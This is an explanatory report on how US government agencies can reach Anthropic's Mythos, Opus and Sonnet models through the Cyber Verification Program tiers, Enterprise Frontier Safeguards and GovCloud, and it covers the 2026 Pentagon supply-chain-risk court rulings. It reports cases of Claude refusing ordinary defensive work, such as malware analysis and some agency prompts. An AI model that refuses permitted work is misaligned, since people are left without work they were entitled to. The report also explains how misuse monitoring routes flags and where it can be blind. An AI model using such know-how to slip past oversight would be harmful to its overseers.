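The first version of this policy would have been very hard to reconcile with ITAR. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock in June, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have employees review them. AWS warned customers that "your data will leave AWS’s data and security boundary". According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, the cloud security researcher Chris Farris objected that this destroyed Bedrock's main advantage as a neutral place between companies and model providers. The problem would have been more serious for a defence contractor, because a reviewer at Anthropic who is a foreign person could not lawfully read the radar code without authorisation.

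AWS has since marked that data-sharing mode as legacy. It also describes a mode in which AWS staff review prompts inside the AWS boundary and share nothing with the model's developer.

According to Anthropic, everyone enrolled in the Cyber Verification Program has to accept data retention, whichever model they use, unless they have an exemption from the retention rules for Fable or Mythos. An agency that used Opus with zero retention may therefore have to give that up to get the looser cyber safeguards. With an exemption, it can use every model in the program without retention, as long as it works only on its own systems.

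Bedrock customers can currently get access only through the exemption, because Bedrock does not support human review of safety flags. It is unclear why AWS's own review mode can't provide that review. Perhaps AWS has not connected it to Anthropic's flags. As of 2 December, Anthropic advised Bedrock customers to ask their account team about an exemption or wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

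### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

EFS is Anthropic's attempt to monitor for misuse without holding the customer's data. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including some in the public sector, and describes it in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. With all its options switched on, it works as follows:

1. The records of prompts and answers go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules.
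2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the records. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities.
3. If the systems detect a worrying pattern, they send a flag to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff look at the records and decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to read them.

Customers can separately choose to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills for storage and data transfer.

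The design suits a government security team well, because its staff may already be vetted and trained to read the data. It also puts a lot of trust in them, because Anthropic's monitoring won't help much if the person misusing Mythos is the one who receives the flags. An agency would be wise to send the flags to somebody outside the team that uses the model.

Anthropic announced EFS alongside Fable 5.1 on 1 September and aimed to make it broadly available in the autumn. In the meantime, it promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. At the start of December, its help page still described EFS as upcoming. Customers can apply through Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* form, but applying doesn't guarantee access.

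### What this means for a GovCloud account

GovCloud accounts most likely need the retention exemption too, although this is not publicly documented. The exemption would suit ITAR work, because without retention there are no stored prompts for an unauthorized person to read. Anthropic and AWS may instead have a separate arrangement for GovCloud, such as having AWS's US staff review the flags, but neither company has described one.

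If agencies get access through the exemption, some of the most sensitive users of Mythos will have the least outside monitoring. The cyber safeguards could still block individual requests, but Anthropic could not compare sessions to spot a stolen password. An agency can partly make up for this by keeping its own records. Anthropic recommends that Bedrock customers keep activity logs for at least 30 days. Agencies that also use Opus or Sonnet through the newer endpoint need to check that their monitoring covers it, because its activity appears under a different name in AWS's audit log, according to InfoQ.

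EFS might eventually remove the need for an exemption, but it may not keep ITAR data inside GovCloud. Storing the records there keeps them under the agency's control, but Anthropic's systems still have to analyse them, and Anthropic has not said publicly where those systems run or whether EFS will work in GovCloud. If they run outside GovCloud, pieces of the radar code could leave the region with the records. A contractor should get written confirmation of where the analysis happens before turning EFS on.

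Teams without export-controlled data can avoid most of these complications by using Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's own service, whose customers are also eligible for the programme. They can reach it through an ordinary AWS account, and the Bedrock restriction doesn't apply. They would have to accept retention or obtain an exemption, and a federal agency would still need to check FedRAMP. But for a state benefits office that wants to scan its own code, GovCloud may not be worth the extra work.

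## Who counts as a verified defender, and what does verification unlock?

A government security team counts as a verified defender once Anthropic has confirmed the organisation's identity, accepted the team's description of its work and received a promise that certain security controls are in place. The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, which all include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but differ in which kinds of security work the cyber safeguards allow.

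### How Project Glasswing became part of the CVP

Anthropic first mentioned the CVP in a footnote to *Project Glasswing* (2026), its April announcement of Mythos Preview. The company promised an "upcoming" program for security professionals whose legitimate work was affected by its new safeguards. Those safeguards arrived nine days later with Opus 4.7, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

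Until October, the program had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet. It was free, and applicants could expect a decision within two business days, according to an earlier help page, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. In an approval email from 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told an applicant that it had adjusted the safeguards "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". A malware analyst and a penetration tester presumably got much the same access, since there was only one level, although that wording suggests permissions tailored to each applicant.

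Project Glasswing, by contrast, gave its members access to Mythos itself, and Anthropic chose them based on how much harm an attack on their software could do. It began with about 50 organisations. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it offered places to about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. No state agency serves close to that many, so most public bodies had little chance of joining.

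Anthropic also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Picking that many by hand would have been impractical. In August, it announced that it would bring Mythos into the CVP, and on 6 October it merged the two programs and introduced the tiers.

Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the top tier, without having to reapply for Anthropic's current models. The fit is slightly odd because Anthropic designed that tier for teams authorised to attack power grids and flight systems, while many Glasswing partners had joined to scan their own code. A healthcare software company that joined in June is now in the top tier, but a similar company applying today for the same work would probably get Defense Access.

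### What each tier permits

In early December, the tiers on Anthropic's help page looked like this:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing rules to detect attacks, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
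| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days (stricter from 15 December) | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days; company-domain accounts; organisation-controlled devices; limits on outbound network traffic; background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
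| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | No target; longer than Red Team Access |

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find ways in, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker against its own side. Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity in addition to a password. An API key is a secret string of characters that a program uses to log in.

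The earlier example of the benefits portal and records service shows how the tiers differ. With Defense Access, the agency's team could ask the model to confirm the flaw on a test copy by opening an invented claimant's file. The team might also want the model to play an intruder who starts with a stolen staff password and gets as far as possible without setting off an alarm, which is red teaming and needs Red Team Access. Specialized Access would apply only if the target were something like a power grid's control system.

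The boundary between the lower two tiers is not very clear. Defense Access covers confirming a vulnerability and Red Team Access covers developing an exploit, but confirming a vulnerability often means exploiting it. The help page gives no rule for separating the two. For a team with Defense Access, the model may crash a test server but refuse to take control of it, which would make it harder to judge how urgent the repair is.

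For most of the controls, Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they are in place. In Claude Console, its developer platform, it also keeps a workspace (a separate area for one team) inactive until the settings meet the requirements. Anthropic's instructions for API keys in the upper tiers conflict. Applicants must replace keys every seven days according to its list of requirements, but must turn them off according to its setup instructions for Claude Console. A red team would be safer planning to work without API keys.

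Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system so that nobody can use it
- physical-world damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

So an agency can't use Mythos to flood its own benefits site with traffic, even to test whether the site would survive. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), a French trade report, specialists in the program accept closer monitoring in return for models without their filters. The monitoring claim is fair, since the program requires data retention by default. "Without filters" is an overstatement, because this list still applies and approved teams still have some requests blocked by mistake.

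### What a government team has to show

To get Defense Access, a government team must verify itself as an organisation, describe what it does, attest to the two controls and accept the terms. It doesn't need to prove past security work. Anthropic puts government teams in the same category as companies, non-profits and universities for this purpose.

Red Team Access requires evidence. A government red team must provide:

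- the team's name, its leader and its approximate size
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- one sign of competence, which can be staff with recognised certificates in offensive security, public work such as research or conference talks, or an internal test report with the sensitive parts removed

This is less than Anthropic asks of a company's in-house red team. The company has to provide all of the above and also prove it has a security program, for example with an independent audit report or a bug bounty scheme that has paid outside researchers for at least a year. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it may reason that a government body is easier to identify and less likely to have commercial certificates.

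In Claude Console, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit of 75 users, so a big department with 30 administrators has only 45 places left for testers. If the department exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under. It can add only people who belong to the team named in the application.

An agency that hires outside testers can't cover them with its own application, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply. The firm can qualify with, for example, a recent credit for a published vulnerability or accreditation to assess cloud services for FedRAMP. Smaller firms without such proof can show at least a year of business registration, public information about their services, two certified testers and a recent example of their work.

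Most operators of critical infrastructure don't need the top tier, Specialized Access, and Anthropic says that running such infrastructure isn't enough to qualify for it. A city water utility mainly needs to investigate alerts and to confirm and fix flaws in its software, all of which Defense Access covers. To get Specialized Access, the utility would have to show that it is authorised to attack systems of this kind and list the activities that Red Team Access doesn't allow. In October, Anthropic started a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to people who protect industrial control systems. This program may be more useful to a small utility than a higher tier.

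The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. In October, Reuters reported in Claims Journal that Anthropic and the government together vet each member of the top tier. The government was involved in who gets Mythos before the tiers existed. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026).

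Anthropic's help page doesn't identify the government agencies involved or explain whether they can veto an applicant. This matters most to states, because a state that wanted to attack-test its own power or transport systems in the top tier would give federal officials some say over which tools it can use. Anthropic describes no such government review for Defense Access or Red Team Access.

### How a state agency gets access

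Suppose the state benefits office applies for Defense Access on Monday 7 December 2026. It has no export-controlled data, so it uses Claude Platform on AWS through an ordinary AWS account. If Anthropic meets its targets, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The office's AWS administrator creates a free Anthropic account with a state email address. The address can't change later, so a personal one would be a mistake. The office submits one application for the whole organisation, and the other staff don't apply.
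2. The administrator opens Anthropic's Verification Portal, enters the 12-digit number of the AWS account and creates a "verification role" in it. Creating the role shows that the applicant really controls the account.
3. The administrator verifies the office as an organisation. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, for these checks, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The administrator needs a physical passport, driving licence or similar card, and possibly a live selfie, as well as the office's legal name, address and business registration number. A state office may not have a registration number, and the help page doesn't explain what to enter instead.
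4. The application describes what the team does and how it will use Claude. The office attests to its security controls, accepts the terms and submits. It can't edit or withdraw the application after that.
5. Anthropic emails its decision on Wednesday 9 December.
6. The administrator returns to the portal and turns on Defense Access for the AWS account. Until then, approval changes nothing. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 should now block less of the team's work.
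7. Mythos 5.2 arrives about five business days after the approval, on Wednesday 16 December. If the office has a committed contract with Anthropic, it also has to complete a short form and accept an offer in the AWS marketplace before Anthropic switches Mythos on.

The office doesn't have to spend those five days waiting, since it can start on the portal's code with Opus.

The office also has to decide who gets access. Defense Access has no default user limit, but Anthropic recommends treating it like any other special privilege and limiting it to the security team and to developers and other staff who do security work. According to the October help page, approval on Claude Platform on AWS applies to every workspace in the linked account. If the office's data analysts also use Claude in that account, they would get the looser safeguards too. A separate AWS account for the security team would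 avoid this.

In this example, from 15 December, the day before Mythos arrives, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and no longer allows long-lived API keys. Many offices text staff a login code, but an employee can be tricked into typing it into a fake website. A hardware security key or a passkey works only with the real site and doesn't give the employee a code to type.

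API keys carry a similar risk. A developer might leave one in a shared file, and whoever found it could use models with relaxed safeguards in the agency's name. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the organisation's own login system and gets a credential that soon expires. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) presents this as a replacement for fixed keys. The benefits office could meet the old rules on 7 December and lose access eight days later, so it makes sense to set up the new logins before applying.

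A team that wants to use Bedrock in GovCloud probably needs the retention exemption first. It must then link Claude Platform on AWS before it links Bedrock, and turn on its tier for the Bedrock account as well. Anthropic's help page has no separate instructions for GovCloud account numbers, so the team should ask its account representative whether the portal accepts them.

An office that Anthropic turns down can keep using the ordinary models and apply again after seven days. A team that applies for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest.

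### When a contractor works on an agency's code

Approval covers internal use, meaning security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Work for a customer is external use and requires a second approval.

A benefits office that scans its own portal is doing internal work, and so is a defence company that checks the code of its own radar. If the state hires a consultancy to scan the portal, the consultancy needs approval for external use. The rule is less clear when a contractor wrote the portal and the state now runs it. In October, Anthropic described external services as work on code and systems "the customer owns or operates". By that definition, the contractor would also need approval for external use, even though it wrote the portal.

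Most contractors would apply as a managed service. Their own staff use the model and review the results, and the agency receives only the finished work, such as a report or patched code. The agency can't prompt the model or see its raw output. Each service needs its own application, with a security contact and the name of a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week.

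Anthropic explained the reasoning in August, when it began adding Mythos 5 to security products. The riskiest situation is one in which a user has direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Somebody who receives only a patch has much less opportunity to misuse it. The order in which Anthropic has opened external use fits this reasoning:

- Managed services have been open since October.
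- Products that keep customers away from the model opened for applications later, with Defense Access and data retention.
- Products that let customers write their own prompts are still unavailable.

Judging a logic bug often takes knowledge of the agency's own rules, but under a managed service, the people who have that knowledge must send every question for the model through the contractor.

The rules also seem to prevent contractors from reviewing an agency's code with Mythos on Bedrock, unless Anthropic makes a special arrangement. Contractors need the retention exemption to join the program there, but Anthropic limits zero retention within the program to internal use. Since Anthropic allows ITAR work only through Bedrock, an agency with export-controlled code might have to rely on its own employees. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could fix this, depending on the terms for external use.

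Some agencies might try to avoid the problem by letting a contractor's staff log in to the agency's own account. Anthropic describes Defense Access as a tier for security teams and other employees, and its help page doesn't discuss contractors who work full-time inside an agency. An agency should get a written answer before relying on this arrangement, because a contractor that serves customers without approval breaks the terms and can lose its place in the program.

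### Organisations that serve the military, intelligence agencies or police

In October, Anthropic listed five considerations that affect eligibility. Four are unsurprising:

- whether the organisation's main work is defensive
- whether Anthropic can confirm who it is
- whether its legal environment creates a risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or force it to hand over access
- which tier it wants

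The fifth concerned whom an organisation ultimately serves. Anthropic saw a higher risk that others would obtain or repurpose the capabilities if an organisation "primarily serves military, intelligence, or law enforcement customers". It took "a more cautious approach in those cases", which is not a ban.

At least one government agency had access to Mythos before the tiers existed. According to GovConWire, a US official said the National Security Agency had used it through Project Glasswing for authorised tests of the agency's internal networks.

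The warning matters for the GovCloud offer because much of the work subject to ITAR belongs to defence contractors, many of which mainly serve the military. In November, Anthropic was therefore advertising Mythos for work typically done by the kinds of customers that had faced extra caution a month earlier. The benefits office doesn't have this problem, but a county that runs both a health department and a sheriff's office might, depending on which of them applies.

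The early December version of the help page no longer contains this passage or the rest of the list. It is still dated 6 October but includes Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic must have edited it after releasing that model on 9 November. It is unclear whether Anthropic dropped the policy, moved it to another document or shortened the page. The missing passage is weak evidence that the company relaxed its approach for the government launch, though the timing might suggest it. Anthropic may still look more closely at a defence contractor's application, so it would be sensible to allow time for that.

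### Should Anthropic be the one to decide?

An obvious objection is that a private company decides who is a legitimate defender. In *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, the commentator claudenews (2026) complains that the program makes Anthropic an arbiter of responsible security research and gives it a lot of discretion.

AppSec Santa ran into this in the spring while analysing malware that searched developers' computers for files belonging to Claude Code, among other tools. When asked to explain how the malware stole login tokens, Claude Code refused and referred the user to the application form. Malware analysis is ordinary defensive work, and today it falls under the lowest tier. But AppSec Santa needed the answer during the investigation. Even a two-day review is slow if the malware is already on an agency's machines, so agencies would do better to apply before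 they have an emergency.

The objection has more force for public bodies than for most companies. State officials are legally responsible for protecting claimants' records and can't hand that responsibility to a supplier. But Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Limiting this power to policy violations gives agencies some protection, although Anthropic also judges whether a violation has occurred.

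Anthropic justifies checking applicants on the grounds that the same capabilities can be used for both defense and attack. Without verification, the company would have to either block useful work or allow dangerous work for everybody. Even claudenews accepts that some friction is right and that Anthropic can't avoid deciding who gets access.

This is a good argument for having a check, and as long as Anthropic restricts its own model, it will be involved in that check. The October changes also answer part of the objection. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose a small number of important organisations. Now a county's security team can apply, with published requirements and a target of two days. OpenAI also runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, and the security company Escape announced within two days that it had joined both that program and the CVP. A team that Anthropic refuses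 can try OpenAI, though it may meet similar rules there.

The argument doesn't justify every feature of the process. In the earlier help page, Anthropic said it expected to sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered them an appeals form. The December page tells applicants to try again after a week, preferably with better evidence, and doesn't mention an appeal. It also gives no figures on refusals, so it is hard to know how common such mistakes are. Publishing refusal rates, giving written reasons and allowing appeals to someone outside the team that made the decision would address much of the complaint without making access easier for attackers.

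In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be ideal for running large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also take over vetting defenders. For now, Anthropic shares the reviews with the government only in the top tier, which most agencies have no reason to join.

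## Which US public bodies may use the models after the disputes of 2026?

Civilian federal agencies and state and local governments that Anthropic has verified may use Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic's models from its own systems and from work contractors do for it, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September. Some of the contractors' other uses are clearly allowed, but the status of others is unclear.

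The exclusion grew out of a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Separately, the government issued an export-control order in June that interrupted the supply of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models were available again by 1 July.

### Anthropic's two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and their relationship with Anthropic was good for most of that time. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling largely in Anthropic's favour, describes the history. The Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal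 government, announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches.

The Pentagon's terms of use were looser than a commercial customer's. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. But in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to the military's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions and refused to drop two:

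- mass surveillance of Americans
- lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself picks a target and launches the strike

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could be very serious. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would be a weak safeguard against them.

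The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is accurate, the objection is easy to understand, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone.

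On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

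### The orders of 27 February

President Trump posted his order on social media the next afternoon, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced AWS, whose cloud the Navy uses, to stop selling Claude to anyone.

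Civilian agencies moved fast. GSA suspended Anthropic's models that day on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, and took Claude out of its purchasing routes. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access. Over the next week or so:

- the Treasury removed the models
- the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic
- the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders
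- the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools at its firewall

None of these agencies had been part of the argument about weapons and surveillance.

### One company, two designations

On 4 March, Anthropic received two letters from the Pentagon, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different law. It had to challenge them in different courts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

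Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code goes back to 2010, when Congress worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. Section 4713 of title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the head of an agency can use it to keep risky products out of that agency's supply chain. The two definitions of a supply chain risk look alike but differ in ways that turned out to matter:

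| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons | Covered information technology products |
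| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |

Both laws require the official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Neither designation applies to purchases by civilian agencies. The 2018 act also allows broader exclusion orders, but Wiley noted in the spring that the government had not issued one against Anthropic.

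Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons for the section 3252 designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company took its case to the press. The designation was final on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "we are very close here".

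### What agencies had in practice

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. GSA restored Claude on 3 April in its own chat tool and on the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies buy from.

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, though it agreed to hear it quickly. The Pentagon's exclusion has therefore remained in force under section 4713 since March.

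Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview the day before, and parts of the government wanted it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules in April for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. In June, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps civilian agencies protect their networks, also received Mythos Preview. The department's leaders had ordered the firewall blocks three months earlier.

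The NSA's use of Mythos Preview is more surprising, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. It means that the designation did not keep the model out of every military body. One possible explanation is that section 4713 governs procurement, so a free trial might fall outside the ban. Anthropic has told the court that its early work with national security customers on securing critical software was free. But access was not guaranteed, and parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5, so a military team can't assume that it may use the models because another team once had access.

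### The export-control order of June

An export-control order led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, soon after Anthropic released them. Both models returned in stages, and the last restrictions on their return ended by 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter about "trusted partners" most likely marked one of those stages.

The order applied to two models and did not affect Opus or Sonnet, but it did affect customers who had never worked with the government. It did not concern surveillance or weapons. The Pentagon's designation covers all of Anthropic's products but only one department's supply chain.

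The June order no longer limits anyone's use of Mythos 5.2, but it shows that an agency can lose access to a model at short notice even when it is allowed to buy that model. A team that relies on Mythos to check urgent patches would be wise to test a second model for the same job.

### Why the California judge ruled for Anthropic

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

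Lin drew much of her evidence from the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memo, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons a manageable negotiation had become a threat. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised the company and cleared it for secret work.

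She also found the security argument weak. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the government did not rebut it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future update. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before approving it, and nothing in the government's record explained why those tests would miss a problem. The government also conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

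The designation also violated section 3252. Lin read that law as aimed at saboteurs, not at a domestic supplier that openly disagrees with its customer. The Pentagon admitted procedural errors and had no record of considering milder measures. The law also did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief on the government's side in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin left it free to do, but a much weaker reason to tell the Treasury to stop using Claude.

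The result for civilian agencies varied:

- **Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency** lost. Lin found that their orders to stop using Claude were unlawful.
- **Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA** won on that claim because their steps looked provisional. They still lost on free speech and due process.
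- **Agencies that Anthropic had sued but that had taken no relevant action** won on every claim.

The president was not a defendant, and Lin rejected the claim that he had exceeded his powers. She left the February order in place but issued an injunction that stops agencies from carrying it out, and she refused the government's request to delay the injunction for a week. The injunction does not require any agency to buy Claude.

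The ruling also did not open the Pentagon to Anthropic. In early September, Michael posted on X that the company remained a supply chain risk for the department and the defence industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. His claim had a basis, because the section 4713 designation was outside Lin's case and still in force.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

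Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao rejected all of Anthropic's arguments on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He gave three reasons:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things the company wants to prevent.
- These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once.
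- A dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas, so the Pentagon could not be sure that Claude would work when needed.

The majority did not find that Anthropic meant any harm, but decided that intent didn't matter. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from the technology trade association CCIA, the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, roughly to operate or control something skilfully, and took "deny" to mean only declining to allow a function. On this reading, a company that openly limits what its product will do can be a supply chain risk.

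On free speech, the majority started with the timeline. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. The talks continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual", in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints.

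Lin had seen retaliation in the events of the same weeks. Both readings fit the dates, because Anthropic's final refusal was also a public statement. The majority's account explains well why the Pentagon stopped wanting to work with Anthropic, but less well why the government went so much further than ending a contract. However, the D.C. Circuit was judging only the section 4713 exclusion, which is narrower than the measures before Lin.

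The two courts also drew different conclusions from the incidents. One of the refusals probably happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when an ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem and that nobody had shown the agency was dissatisfied. The overseas dispute began with a remark by an Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

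Whether Anthropic received a fair process is also disputed. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but an agency head can delay it for an urgent national security reason. The majority found the process adequate because Anthropic received prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that in early June the Pentagon turned down Anthropic's request for reconsideration. The urgency is hard to believe because Michael's "very close" email shows that he was still trying to sign a contract with the company a day after its exclusion.

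The judges had hinted at the result when they heard the case in May. Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model a "fundamental black box". Both remarks would apply equally to other Pentagon suppliers' AI models. If unpredictability alone were enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any of them.

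### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the free speech question. In her view, Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. Anthropic, by contrast, had put its limits in a contract the Pentagon could read.

She also noted that most software comes with licence terms. If declining to allow a use counts as manipulation under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

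"Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and a general word in such a list usually takes its meaning from the words before it, which favours Henderson. Two other features of the wording favour the majority. "Maliciously" applies to only one item in the list, so Congress evidently knew how to require bad intent and did not do so throughout. The statute also uses "any person" where the older law uses "an adversary". Because of that difference, each court could be right about the statute before it, but they also disagree about why the government acted, and at most one can be right about that.

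Henderson's dissent seems stronger on the purpose of the law. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

The majority's reading could also matter to cyber defenders outside the military. Claude Gov, the version built for national security users, has a monitoring system that can't intervene in what the model does. But the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5.2 can block requests even from verified users, which is much closer to "declining to allow" a function. Section 4713 is not limited to the Pentagon, so the head of a civilian agency could in principle cite those blocks as grounds for excluding Anthropic, though no agency is known to have tried.

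### What has happened since September

After the ruling, Anthropic said it was considering "all options" (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also objects that Hegseth skipped the required notice and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

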